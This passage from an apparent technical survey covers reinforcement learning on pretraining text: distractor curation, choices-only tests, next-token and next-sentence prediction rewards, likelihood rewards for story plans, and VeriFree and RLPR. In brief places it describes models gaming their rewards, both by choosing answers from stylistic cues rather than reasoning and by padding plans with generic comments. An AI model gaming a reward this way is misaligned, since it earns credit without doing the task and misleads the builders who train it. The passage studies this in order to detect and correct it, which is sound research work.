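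The quality of the distractors mattered more. Guo and colleagues had a model attempt each question eight times and measured the strength of each distractor as its share of the wrong choices. They then cut every question to two options, the right answer and one distractor, and tested the trained models on ten-option questions:

| Distractor kept for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
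| The weakest | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| One at random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| The strongest | 53.22 | 46.98 |

Weak distractors hurt performance a lot, but the strongest were less than 1 point better than random ones. With weak distractors, the models soon got many questions right in every attempt, and their responses became shorter. A distractor's strength also depends on which model is answering. When the researchers kept the distractor that the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 chose most often, both models did slightly worse than with a random one.

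This doesn't show that Lu and colleagues were wrong to use nine options. They chose that number from one model's success rate and didn't compare models trained with different numbers of options. Their problems were also different, with long pieces of mathematics as options. But they had GPT-5 write the distractors and didn't check whether the policy would choose each one. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a builder should make that check before adding more options, and vary the number of options during training.

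### Replacing the options nobody chooses

Guo and colleagues turned this check into a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation:

1. The model to be trained attempts the question several times. Distractors that it never chooses are removed.
2. Another model writes replacements, which stay if the first model chooses them at least once.
3. Once there are enough distractors, the other model writes a rival to the weakest one. The rival replaces it only if the first model chooses it more often.
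4. After seven rounds, the procedure keeps the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it keeps the one that the model gets right least often.

For about 10,000 medical exam questions, this took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself. The researchers compared it with training on the original options and with three ways of turning the questions into short-answer ones. The scores are averages over five medical tests:

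| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Questions rewritten by a model as short-answer ones | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Curated distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

Curation added 1.73 and 2.45 points over the original options. Its advantage over short-answer training is harder to interpret, because four of the five tests are multiple-choice. On PubMedQA, the fifth test, curation was best for Qwen2-7B, but Llama did better after short-answer training. A bigger model didn't reliably write better distractors. When each model wrote its own distractors, the averages were 42.39 and 52.49.

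The measure of strength may also be unreliable for individual questions. Guo and colleagues print one full example, a question about a heart murmur after a heart attack. The model always answered the original version correctly, and they present the final version as much harder. But the three distractors are word for word the same in both versions. This may be a mistake in the write-up. If it isn't, the apparent increase in difficulty came from chance variation in the model's attempts.

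### Distractors that are also right

A distractor can attract the policy because it is also correct. Guo and colleagues used a language model to check proposed distractors, and in 35,000 rounds of curation it caught 652 that meant the same as the answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". But they instructed it to reject a distractor only if the meaning was completely identical, so a different answer that is also right could get through. Curation makes this more likely because it keeps the distractors the policy chooses most often.

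One of Lu and colleagues' examples has this problem. The task is to complete a C program that reserves memory for a grid of whole numbers. The correct option reserves space for five numbers in each row. One distractor instead reserves space for five pointers, or memory addresses. On ordinary computers a pointer is at least as large as a whole number, so the program wastes some memory but works. It would pass a test suite, but the multiple-choice verifier scores it 0.

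*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) found similar faults in MMLU-Pro, a test made from the older MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. From MMLU to MMLU-Pro, the share of questions that the paper's checking tool flagged for having more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%, and the share flagged for implausible distractors from 7% to 17%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the answer is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change".

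### Answering without the passage

A simple way to look for giveaways is a choices-only test, in which a model sees the options but not the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran this test on 27 models, and most beat random guessing. Every model trained to reason at length before answering did better than the ones that weren't, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance.

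To compare tests with different numbers of options, Raman and colleagues rescaled the accuracy $A$ on questions with $k$ options:

$$\frac{kA-1}{k-1}$$

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. With nine options, a choices-only accuracy of 25% gives (9 × 0.25 − 1)/8, or about 0.16.

On this scale, most models exploited MMLU-Pro's ten options less than MMLU's four, but two Mistral models exploited them more. The reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro more than the other models exploited MMLU. More and harder options therefore reduce the problem for most models but don't remove it.

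The options also help when the question is present. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to write an answer without them. Part of this gain is harmless, since a model can work out an approximate answer and pick the nearest option. But that explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with the options and failed without them.

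To try to stop models from finding the answer by elimination, Raman and colleagues replaced the right answer in some questions with a statement that no other option was correct. In others, the statement replaced a wrong answer. Most models scored lower, many by 2 to 15 points. A builder could do the same with hidden passages, but the new option introduces its own bias. When the question was missing, reasoning models chose the statement 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time.

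Answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a fault. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a list containing a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other items are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. To tell these apart, the researchers had models choose an answer and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

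That distinction is less reassuring for hidden passages, because nine versions of the same missing step usually make the subject obvious. A policy could guess the question correctly and still choose by style, so how it rejects the wrong options matters more. Ruling out an equation because the atoms don't balance uses some chemistry, even if it skips the reasoning the builder had in mind, while choosing the longest option doesn't use any.

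### One author for the answer and another for the rest

In Golden Goose, the right option often comes from a textbook or a forum post, while GPT-5 writes all the wrong ones. A policy could learn to spot the text that GPT-5 didn't write, which would be a construction artifact. The risk is probably smaller for web pages that GPT-5 summarised first, because the right option may then be in GPT-5's own words. Even so, GPT-5 wrote the distractors for a different purpose, and making a true statement false can leave signs.

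The published examples contain several clues to the right option. In a cybersecurity question from Lu and colleagues, the right option makes a limited claim about a file with a known name, while one distractor says that directory operations "always" degrade and another says that an attacker can block "any file at all". Exam writers avoid such absolute terms because they often give away a wrong option, and Balepur and colleagues' tool checks for them. In a medical example from the cross-lingual work, the right option is a grammatical sentence, while most distractors are missing a verb. In one of the same work's cybersecurity examples, the right option is three sentences long, while at least two distractors are one sentence long.

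Lu and colleagues don't report a choices-only test of GooseReason. The closest evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, which also combines exam answers with distractors written by models. MMLU-Pro was harder for most models to exploit than MMLU, so mixed authorship doesn't necessarily make a test easy to exploit. But those models hadn't been trained on MMLU-Pro's format with a reward for every right choice. Reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of similar tasks gives a policy far more opportunity to learn stylistic cues.

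A builder can test for this by training a copy of the policy on the options alone, without the passages. With nine options, chance accuracy is about 11%. If the copy does much better than that on new tasks, and better than it did before training, it has learned to use something in the options. The builder can then look at which options the copy chooses and compare their length, grammar and wording.

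Having one model rewrite all nine options would make the style more uniform, but it could change which of them are true. When Balepur and colleagues asked three strong models to fix specific writing faults in TruthfulQA questions, between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault. A builder who rewrites the options therefore has to repeat the choices-only test and the checks for second right answers.

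## Predicting the next word or sentence

Golden Goose needs a strong model to write the wrong options for every gap. A builder can avoid that step by cutting a document off partway and asking the policy what comes next. The policy reasons in writing before it predicts, which it does not do in pretraining. The verifier then compares the prediction with what the author wrote. Any document can supply one such task for each of its words or sentences.

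### One sentence scored three ways

Suppose the chemistry passage continues, "Adding more ammonia dissolves the solid, and the liquid turns dark blue." Researchers have tried three main ways of scoring the policy on a sentence like this:

| Scoring rule | Where the text stops | What the policy writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | After "Adding more ammonia" | "dissolves" | 1 |
| | | "redissolves" | 0 |
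| Judge of meaning | Before the sentence | "The precipitate disappears in excess ammonia, giving a deep blue solution." | 1 |
| | | "The solid slowly turns black." | 0 |
| Likelihood gain | After "Adding more ammonia" | A thought that raises the probability of "dissolves" from 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.92 |
| | | A thought that lowers it from 0.20 to 0.05 | −1.39 |

Exact match takes the least compute, but it rejects "redissolves", which is chemically correct. The judge accepts paraphrases but has to read every prediction. The likelihood rule only needs the model to generate a thought, without a prediction.

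### Matching the next token

Dong and colleagues used exact match in Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it is identical to the start of the real continuation and ends where one of the real tokens ends. "Dissolves the" therefore also earns 1, while "dissol" earns 0 unless a token ends there. The researchers also tried checking only the first token, and giving partial credit for wrong tokens to which the model gave a high probability, but neither change made much difference.

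The training text was Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many tokens in a solution are obvious, so the researchers used a small model to measure the *entropy* at each position:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. The researchers removed the low-entropy positions and trained on the rest, with eight attempts at each.

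The policy was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. This table shows how often it predicted the next token correctly in held-out solutions:

| | Entropy above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, predicting directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Before RPT, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

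Reasoning first made the untrained model much worse. Some of the drop came from confusion about the task, since a clearer prompt raised the model's initial accuracy from 3% to 6% in a separate test. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Qwen3-1.7B fell from 47.5% to 10.7% on the easiest group of tokens when it had to reason first. Most of RPT's improvement therefore came from learning to do the exercise at all. RPT gained 3 to 4 points over direct prediction, with up to about 8,000 tokens of reasoning allowed for each prediction.

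The training carried over to other tasks. The model's score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. After a short round of ordinary RLVR, it solved 58.3% of 200 test problems, compared with 52.7% for the same model without RPT, a difference of about 11 problems.

As a control, Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. That model solved only 10.7% of the problems, and 13.0% after RLVR. These low scores don't show that reinforcement learning was essential, because the control was at a disadvantage. Published solutions are short, and a reasoning model that trains only on short solutions can stop reasoning at length.

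Some of the reward in this task is for guessing how textbooks are laid out. In one example, the text breaks off after "we can go over some", in a passage about the length of a vector. The policy's written reasoning lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words, then covers whether a new section might start there and whether the next word begins with a space.

### Judging the next sentence

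Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had the policy predict whole sentences. Their method, RLPT, alternates between two tasks. In one, the policy predicts the next sentence from the text so far. In the other, it predicts a missing sentence from the text before it and the sentence after it. A language model then judges whether the prediction means the same as the original.

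At first, the judge compared the prediction with exactly one hidden sentence. This was too strict because sentences vary widely in how much they contain, from a single formula to the solution of a whole subproblem. The policy often wrote the content of several sentences at once and got no reward, even when all of it was right.

The researchers therefore gave the judge the next several sentences of the source text and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of them in meaning. In the chemistry example, suppose the policy predicts that the solid dissolves, the liquid turns dark blue, and the colour comes from a copper–ammonia ion. The prediction now earns 1 if it matches the textbook's next two sentences in meaning. The change made training more stable and improved results on mathematics problems.

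Under the looser rule, a prediction that correctly covers one sentence earns as much reward as one that covers three, which encourages short, safe predictions. The judge will also still reject a sensible continuation that the author didn't write, a problem that a later section discusses.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses a method halfway between predicting tokens and predicting sentences. At selected positions, the model continues the text for several tokens. The reward depends on how similar the continuation is in meaning to the real one, so several plausible continuations can earn some credit.

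Li and colleagues started with base models and first trained them to follow instructions. These are some of the scores before and after RLPT:

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.4 → 59.4 | 77.8 → 80.8 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.7 → 36.2 | 59.7 → 64.8 | 64.9 → 68.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 16.7 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 39.4 | 45.5 → 47.5 |

The largest gains are on GPQA-Diamond, but they are also the hardest to interpret. The test has only 198 questions, so Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.1 points is about 16 questions. Random guessing among the four options for each question would score 25%. Llama started well below that, so it was probably often failing to give a usable answer, and part of its gain may come from learning to give one.

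Qwen3-4B started at 20.6% on AIME 2024. RLPT alone raised this to 27.2%, and ordinary RLVR alone raised it to 27.6%. Using RLPT first and then RLVR gave 29.9%, 2.3 points more than RLVR alone.

The researchers got these results by training on both raw text, from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, and curated question-and-answer data for mathematics. Predicting the next sentence of a worked answer is much closer to solving a problem than predicting the next sentence of an encyclopedia article. The 2025 paper also has no control trained on the same text by ordinary prediction, so some of the gain may come simply from seeing more good text. In the later version, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report improvements on Qwen3-8B-Base of 4.6% in continued pretraining and 3.4% after post-training.

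### Rewarding a thought for being useful

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, score the thought itself. The policy reads the text so far, $x_{<t}$, and writes a thought $c$. The reward is the amount by which the thought raises the log-probability of the true next token, $x_t$:

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the policy's probability after the thought, and $\bar p$ is the probability from a second copy of the model that doesn't get to think. If the thought raises the probability of "dissolves" from 0.20 to 0.50, the reward is ln 0.50 − ln 0.20, or about 0.92 nats. (A *nat* is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

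The second copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the policy's. If the copy never changed, the policy could eventually earn rewards just by becoming a better predictor, with or without thoughts. If the copy always matched the policy exactly, the rewards would shrink towards zero.

The likelihood rule gives a signal even when every attempt is poor. If four unhelpful thoughts score −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, their average is −0.55, so training favours the last thought most because it is the least harmful. Under exact match, eight wrong predictions would all score 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

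The rule also discourages overconfidence. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If a thought moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, half the time and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, the other half. The average is −0.51, so the policy does better by keeping the probabilities equal. With exact match, the average reward is the same however the policy chooses between the two words.

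Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to one randomly chosen token per document, with 16 thoughts for each. They compared this with ordinary pretraining on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of questions and answers that involve reasoning. These are Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average scores on mathematics and science tests:

| Further training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.19 |
| Ordinary pretraining, 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
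| Ordinary pretraining, 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

The 6-billion-token run is the important control because it used about as much computation as RLP, counting what RLP used to write its thoughts. RLP still scored 5.3 points higher. (The paper's appendix gives this control's score as 35.60 in one place, but that score belongs to a different run.) The estimate of RLP's computation also favored the control, because it assumed that generating a token takes as much computation as training on one. However, generation is slow in practice, and each RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a step of ordinary training.

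RLP also worked on text that wasn't written as questions and answers. Training on academic papers gave an average of 41.71, and training on mathematics textbooks gave 41.62. Those runs had no control that used the same amount of computation.

The advantage shrank when the models went through further training. In a longer run on a general mix of text, RLP led ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens by 5.2 points. After both models had the same imitation training and RLVR, the lead was 2.6 points. With a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, RLP's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. The model without RLP was ahead by 2 points on one of the three averages behind that last figure, for science questions answered several times. Later training would probably have produced much of the initial gain anyway.

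Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with their own run of RPT. With the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 45.95 in mathematics and RPT averaged 36.66. This doesn't show which reward is better in general, because both runs started from a base model, while Dong and colleagues designed RPT for a model that could already reason. RPT's all-or-nothing reward is harder to learn from when the policy rarely succeeds.

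The length of the thoughts matters a lot. In a separate set of runs, limiting thoughts to 2,048 tokens gave an average of 42.17, and doubling that limit barely changed the average. Limiting them to 64 tokens gave 11.50, far below the untrained model's 34.03.

*LoopRPT* applies a similar reward without written thoughts. It uses a looped model, which runs the same layers up to four times before producing each token. The reward for each pass is the gain in log-probability over a slowly updated copy of the model, minus a penalty for extra passes. On the hardest tokens, a 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.2%, while the average number of passes fell from 3.51 to 2.28.

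### Choosing what to hide

Most positions in a document make poor reasoning tasks under any of these rules. After "copper sul", the rest of the word is obvious. Other details are arbitrary, such as whether the next exercise uses 20 or 25 millilitres of solution, and reasoning can't reveal them. Some words can be copied from earlier text. Once a passage has mentioned copper hydroxide, the policy can predict the next mention by looking back.

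The same thing happens with sentences. Li and colleagues give an example of good reasoning in which the policy predicts the result of a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in mathematics. But the text before the gap apparently already contained both parts of the answer, one of which was zero, so the policy only had to write down the other.

A useful target is one that the policy can predict only by reasoning. Entropy is a poor way to find such targets because it is high for arbitrary words as well as difficult ones. It can also be high when the most likely word is right.

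Yinhao Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the entropy filter directly in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* They took 2,048 tokens from the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. These tokens were supposedly hard, but the model predicted about 48% of them correctly without reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 29% to 55% during RPT-style training, ending only about 7 points above its accuracy without reasoning.

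A more direct filter would compare the policy's accuracy with and without reasoning at each position and keep the positions where reasoning helps. This requires extra rollouts, though the builder could run the comparison on a sample of each document.

RLP's reward includes nearly the same comparison. If the next word is obvious, every thought gets a reward close to zero and the update is tiny. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would magnify tiny differences, but RLP doesn't. Arbitrary words are more of a problem. A thought that mentions 25 millilitres by a lucky guess gets a large reward if the author wrote 25. Such rewards should average out over many documents, but they add noise.

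Hiding a sentence in the middle of a passage makes some arbitrary details predictable, because the sentence after it narrows the possibilities. That later sentence can also give the answer away, much as the OH⁻ in the second ammonia equation gives a clue to the first.

### Hiding words that need the picture

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMRPT*, worked out a full set of rules for choosing what to hide in the captions of images. They wanted the policy to look at the picture, but many words in a caption are easy to guess from the others. Their method first finds words that depend on the picture:

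1. A model that can process images reads the caption with its picture. For each sentence, the researchers measure how much of the model's attention goes to the picture instead of the text. Sentences with a high share go forward.
2. A second model reads the caption without the picture and marks the words that a person would need the picture to know.

Four more rules stop the caption from revealing the answer. Suppose the caption is "A red kite flies over a beach. The kite has a yellow tail."

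- Each task hides only one item. If "red", "kite" and "yellow" all qualify, the caption becomes three tasks. The researchers wanted to prevent the policy from using one gap to work out another.
- Only the first appearance of a repeated word can be hidden. If the task hid the second "kite", the policy could copy the first.
- The task leaves out every sentence after the one with the gap. Otherwise, the second sentence would reveal the first "kite".
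- Tasks from the same caption stay in order during training. The task that hides "yellow" shows the word "red", so it has to come after the task that hides "red".

The same rules could apply to a textbook if a different test replaced the first two steps. For example, the builder could keep a term only if a model can predict it from the whole chapter but not from its sentence alone.

The scoring rule is weaker than the masking rules because an answer earns full credit even if it matches only the beginning of the hidden words. If the hidden words are "a red kite", the answer "a" earns full credit.

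Zheng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-VL models in this way and tested them on seven benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on all seven, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The 3-billion-parameter model improved on six, by up to 2.2 points, and fell slightly on the seventh, which tests chart reading.

The caption training made a bigger difference when the researchers then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems with images. The original 3-billion-parameter model's score on the chart benchmark fell from 84.1% to 67.7%, while the model trained on captions stayed at 83.7%. The models used for comparison had no extra training on the captions, so the results don't show how much the choice of hidden words contributed.

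### The same text without reinforcement learning

A builder who has good text could also use ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the text. The control in Dong and colleagues' experiment did this badly, because it trained a reasoning model on short solutions alone. Tang and colleagues tried a better version, Mixed SFT, which combines short solutions and long examples of reasoning in a single stage so that the model can learn from the solutions without losing the habit of reasoning.

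They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and two sets of data from an online mathematics forum. One had 421,000 short solutions written by people. The other had 152,000 long solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for forum problems, all with correct final answers. The researchers prepared the model in five ways and then gave each version the same RLVR training. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems:

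| Preparation | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Long solutions only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| Long solutions, then RPT-style prediction of short ones | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| Long solutions, then RLPT-style prediction of short ones | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Short solutions, then long ones | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Short and long solutions mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Prediction with rewards added about 5 points to the final score of the model that had seen only long solutions. But the mixture scored more than 3 points higher, and the two reinforcement learning methods each needed over 60 times as many GPU hours to use the short solutions. The mixture was also ahead on GPQA-Diamond, with 61.0% after RLVR compared with 57.7% and 56.3%.

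Before RLVR, the mixture looked like the worst choice by far. The model had learned two styles of answer and often skipped its reasoning or formatted the answer incorrectly, but RLVR quickly fixed this. A researcher who looked only at the first column would have picked the wrong method, which is a reason to be careful with the RLPT and RLP results from before RLVR.

The reinforcement learning methods might have done worse because they got through less of the text. To check this, Tang and colleagues added RPT-style or RLPT-style training after the mixture, when the model had already seen all the short solutions. The final AIME 2024 score was 86.4% or 87.2%, compared with 87.5% without the extra stage.

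The policy's reasoning also became less varied during RPT-style training. Its responses grew shorter and came to follow a few templates for completing the nearby text, whatever the subject. The researchers changed the training to keep the responses long and varied, but this slightly lowered the final scores. The loss of variety therefore doesn't seem to be what limited the method's performance.

This is strong evidence against using exact match or a judge on mathematical solutions when a method that needs less compute is available. It is weaker evidence about RLP, which the researchers didn't test. It also comes from one base model, one ratio of short to long solutions, and text from a field where a program can check the final answers. The long solutions in the mixture had passed such a check. In history or law, a builder would have plenty of text but no equally simple way to choose good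 examples of reasoning to mix with it.

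## Rewarding a plan by how well it predicts a long hidden text

A novelist has to plan well beyond the next sentence. To train that skill, a builder could hide a whole chapter of a novel and ask the policy to write it, but the attempt would be hard to score. No policy will match 2,500 tokens of someone else's prose word for word, so every rollout would score 0 under exact match.

Alternatively, the hidden chapter stays fixed and the policy writes only its reasoning or a plan. The verifier then measures how much the plan raises the probability that a language model assigns to the real chapter. RLP does something similar with a single token in place of the chapter.

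### Planning the next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) call this task next-chapter prediction. The policy reads about 6,400 tokens of "story information":

- a sketch of the whole story
- a summary of the chapters so far
- character sheets for the three main characters
- the full text of the previous chapter
- a synopsis of the next chapter, on average 7.4% as long as the chapter itself

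In one example, from Liz Moore's novel *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis mentions that Peter tells Carl his son is missing. In the chapter, Peter tells him by phone, and the two have hardly ever spoken before. The policy's plan has to supply this kind of detail.

The reward is called VR-CLI, short for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the starting model, the *generator*, reads the story information. The verifier records the generator's perplexity on the real chapter. This doesn't depend on the plan, so the builder can compute it before training.
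2. The policy reasons about the story information and finishes with a detailed plan.
3. The generator reads the story information and the plan, and the verifier records its perplexity on the same chapter again.
4. The reward depends on the percentage by which the perplexity fell.

With $x$ for the story information, $a$ for the plan and $y$ for the real chapter, the improvement is

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

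An improvement below 0.05% earns 0. From there up to 1% the reward is 0.5, from 1% to 2% it is 0.9, and from 2% it is 1. If the perplexity without a plan is 20.0, four possible plans score like this:

| Perplexity with the plan | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | −0.5% | 0 |
| 19.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 19.7 | 1.5% | 0.9 |
| 19.5 | 2.5% | 1 |

The percentages are small because a plan does little to help predict most of the words in a chapter, which follow from grammar and the previous sentence. But a 1.5% improvement raises the log-likelihood by about 0.015 per token, which adds up to about 38 over a chapter of 2,500 tokens and makes the chapter e³⁸ times as probable.

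The low first threshold helps at the start of training, when good plans are rare. Before training, plans from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made the real chapters slightly harder to predict on average, with an improvement of −0.06%. The disadvantage of thresholds is that a plan with a 10% improvement gets no more reward than one with a 2% improvement.

Once the policy is trained, the generator writes a new chapter from the policy's plan. Training doesn't change the generator, so any improvement in its chapters has to come from the plans.

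### What readers preferred

Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels that they list as published in 2024 or later. They trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books and kept four books for validation and four for the final test. For the test, they recruited readers who worked in creative writing to compare two continuations at a time, given the story information. Each comparison took about half an hour.

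Each pair of methods got 20 judgements, one for each of five chapters from the four test books. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Trained plans compared with | Preferred trained plans | Preferred the other | No preference | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 13 | 4 | 3 | 76.5% |
| Plans from the untrained model | 11 | 6 | 3 | 64.7% |
| No plan, but a generator fine-tuned on the training chapters | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90.0% |

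The preference probabilities leave out ties. With ties included, trained plans won 65% of the comparisons with no plan and 55% of those with untrained plans. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as the 13 to 4 result against no plan would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 11 to 6 result against untrained plans would occur about a third of the time. This is fair evidence that trained plans are better than no plan, but only weak evidence that the training improved the plans.

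Compared with no plan, the trained plans did best on creativity (81.2% preference) and language (80.0%) but were about level on plot (52.9%) and characters (46.7%), which is surprising for a method that trains planning. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less, with an overall preference of 52.9% over no plan.

The researchers also checked whether the perplexity improvement agrees with readers' preferences. Over 60 comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Disagreement among the readers limits how high the correlation could go. When three readers judged the same pairs, their agreement on overall quality was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

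In early tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything a model wrote, so the researchers stopped making that comparison. The results therefore show an improvement among fairly weak chapters.

### How much the story information gives away

Two parts of the story information come from the text that the task is supposed to hide. The synopsis summarises the hidden chapter, and the sketch of the whole story draws on summaries of every chapter, including the last. The policy therefore doesn't have to decide what happens next, only how it happens. An author with an outline is in a similar position, but anyone using the trained model on a new story would have to write the outline first.

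The generator also receives the synopsis when the verifier measures the baseline, so a plan that merely repeats it should gain little, though it may still gain something by putting the relevant facts immediately before the chapter. The policy's reasoning copied more after training, as the share of its three-word sequences that were absent from the story information fell from 60.7% to 29.8%. For the finished chapters, that share stayed at about 77%. Much of what the policy learned may have been which facts to bring forward, a useful skill for a writer but a narrower one than inventing a plot.

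### Subtracting the gain on someone else's chapter

Some plans raised the reward without being about the chapter. In a follow-up, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) found that the original reward led to repetitive plans full of generic comments. One plan, for a scene in which the police are holding a character called Louise, contained repeated comments on how important the chapter was and how eager the reader would be to know what happened next. Such comments presumably help a little with predicting any chapter of any novel.

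The researchers therefore added a contrastive term. The verifier also measures how much the plan helps to predict a random chapter $c'$ from a different book, and subtracts half of that from the improvement on the real chapter $c$:

$$R = I(c) - 0.5\, I(c')$$

Suppose a generic plan improves prediction of the real chapter by 1.5% and of a random other chapter by 1.2%. Half of the second improvement is subtracted from the first, so the plan scores 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. A specific plan that gives the same 1.5% improvement on the real chapter but makes the other chapter 0.4% harder to predict scores 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. Because only half is subtracted, generic advice still gets some reward, and a plan that improves prediction of both chapters by 1.5% scores 0.75. All the plans in a GRPO group are scored with the same random chapter.

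With the new reward, the ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. In the plan for Louise's scene, an officer confronted her with another character's accusation, and she answered sarcastically while worrying about her brother. Her reaction, unlike the accusation, did not come straight from the synopsis. Subtracting the gain on another chapter of the same book would require even more specific plans, but the researchers note that it might also discourage true statements about characters who appear in both chapters.

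The new plans are clearly more varied, but the study's readers didn't compare chapters made under the two rewards, so it isn't known whether the contrastive term also produces better fiction.

### Scoring short answers by their probability

Likelihood can also replace the judge when the hidden target is a short answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called VeriFree, in which the policy reasons about a question and the reference answer then goes where the policy's own answer would. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

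Suppose that after some reasoning, the policy would give the reference answer 30% of the time. An exact-match verifier would give that reasoning a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree always gives it 0.3, which is the same on average but less noisy. The two are equivalent only if there is a single correct way to write the answer. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy is more likely to write 1.6, VeriFree gives a low reward even though 1.6 is correct. Allowing for equivalent answers improved results slightly in a test on mathematics problems.

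Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with training that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Untrained | Verifier model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

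VeriFree did about as well as the verifier model, and it doesn't require running a second model during training.

The limit is seven tokens because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very low. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of two three-token answers, one with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that might reflect only a choice between synonyms. The average token probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.55.

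RLPR uses the average and subtracts the average that the same answer gets with no reasoning, so that an answer doesn't earn a reward just for being easy. It then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and tested it on TheoremQA, which asks for applications of scientific and mathematical theorems. The model scored 41.4 before this training and 55.4 after it. It scored 52.7 when they left out the subtraction, and 33.5, below its score before training, when they used the product instead of the average. VeriFree, with its limit on answer length, reached 47.6 when they ran it on the same base model.

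Averaging the word probabilities can also hide a serious error. Suppose the reference answer is "The drug is not safe", and the policy gives "not" a probability of 0.01 and every other word 0.95. The average is still 0.76, although the policy is almost sure that the drug is safe. The product is 0.008, which reflects the error, but it would drop just as far for an unlikely word that didn't matter, and then it would be too sensitive.

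### Why raw probability vanishes

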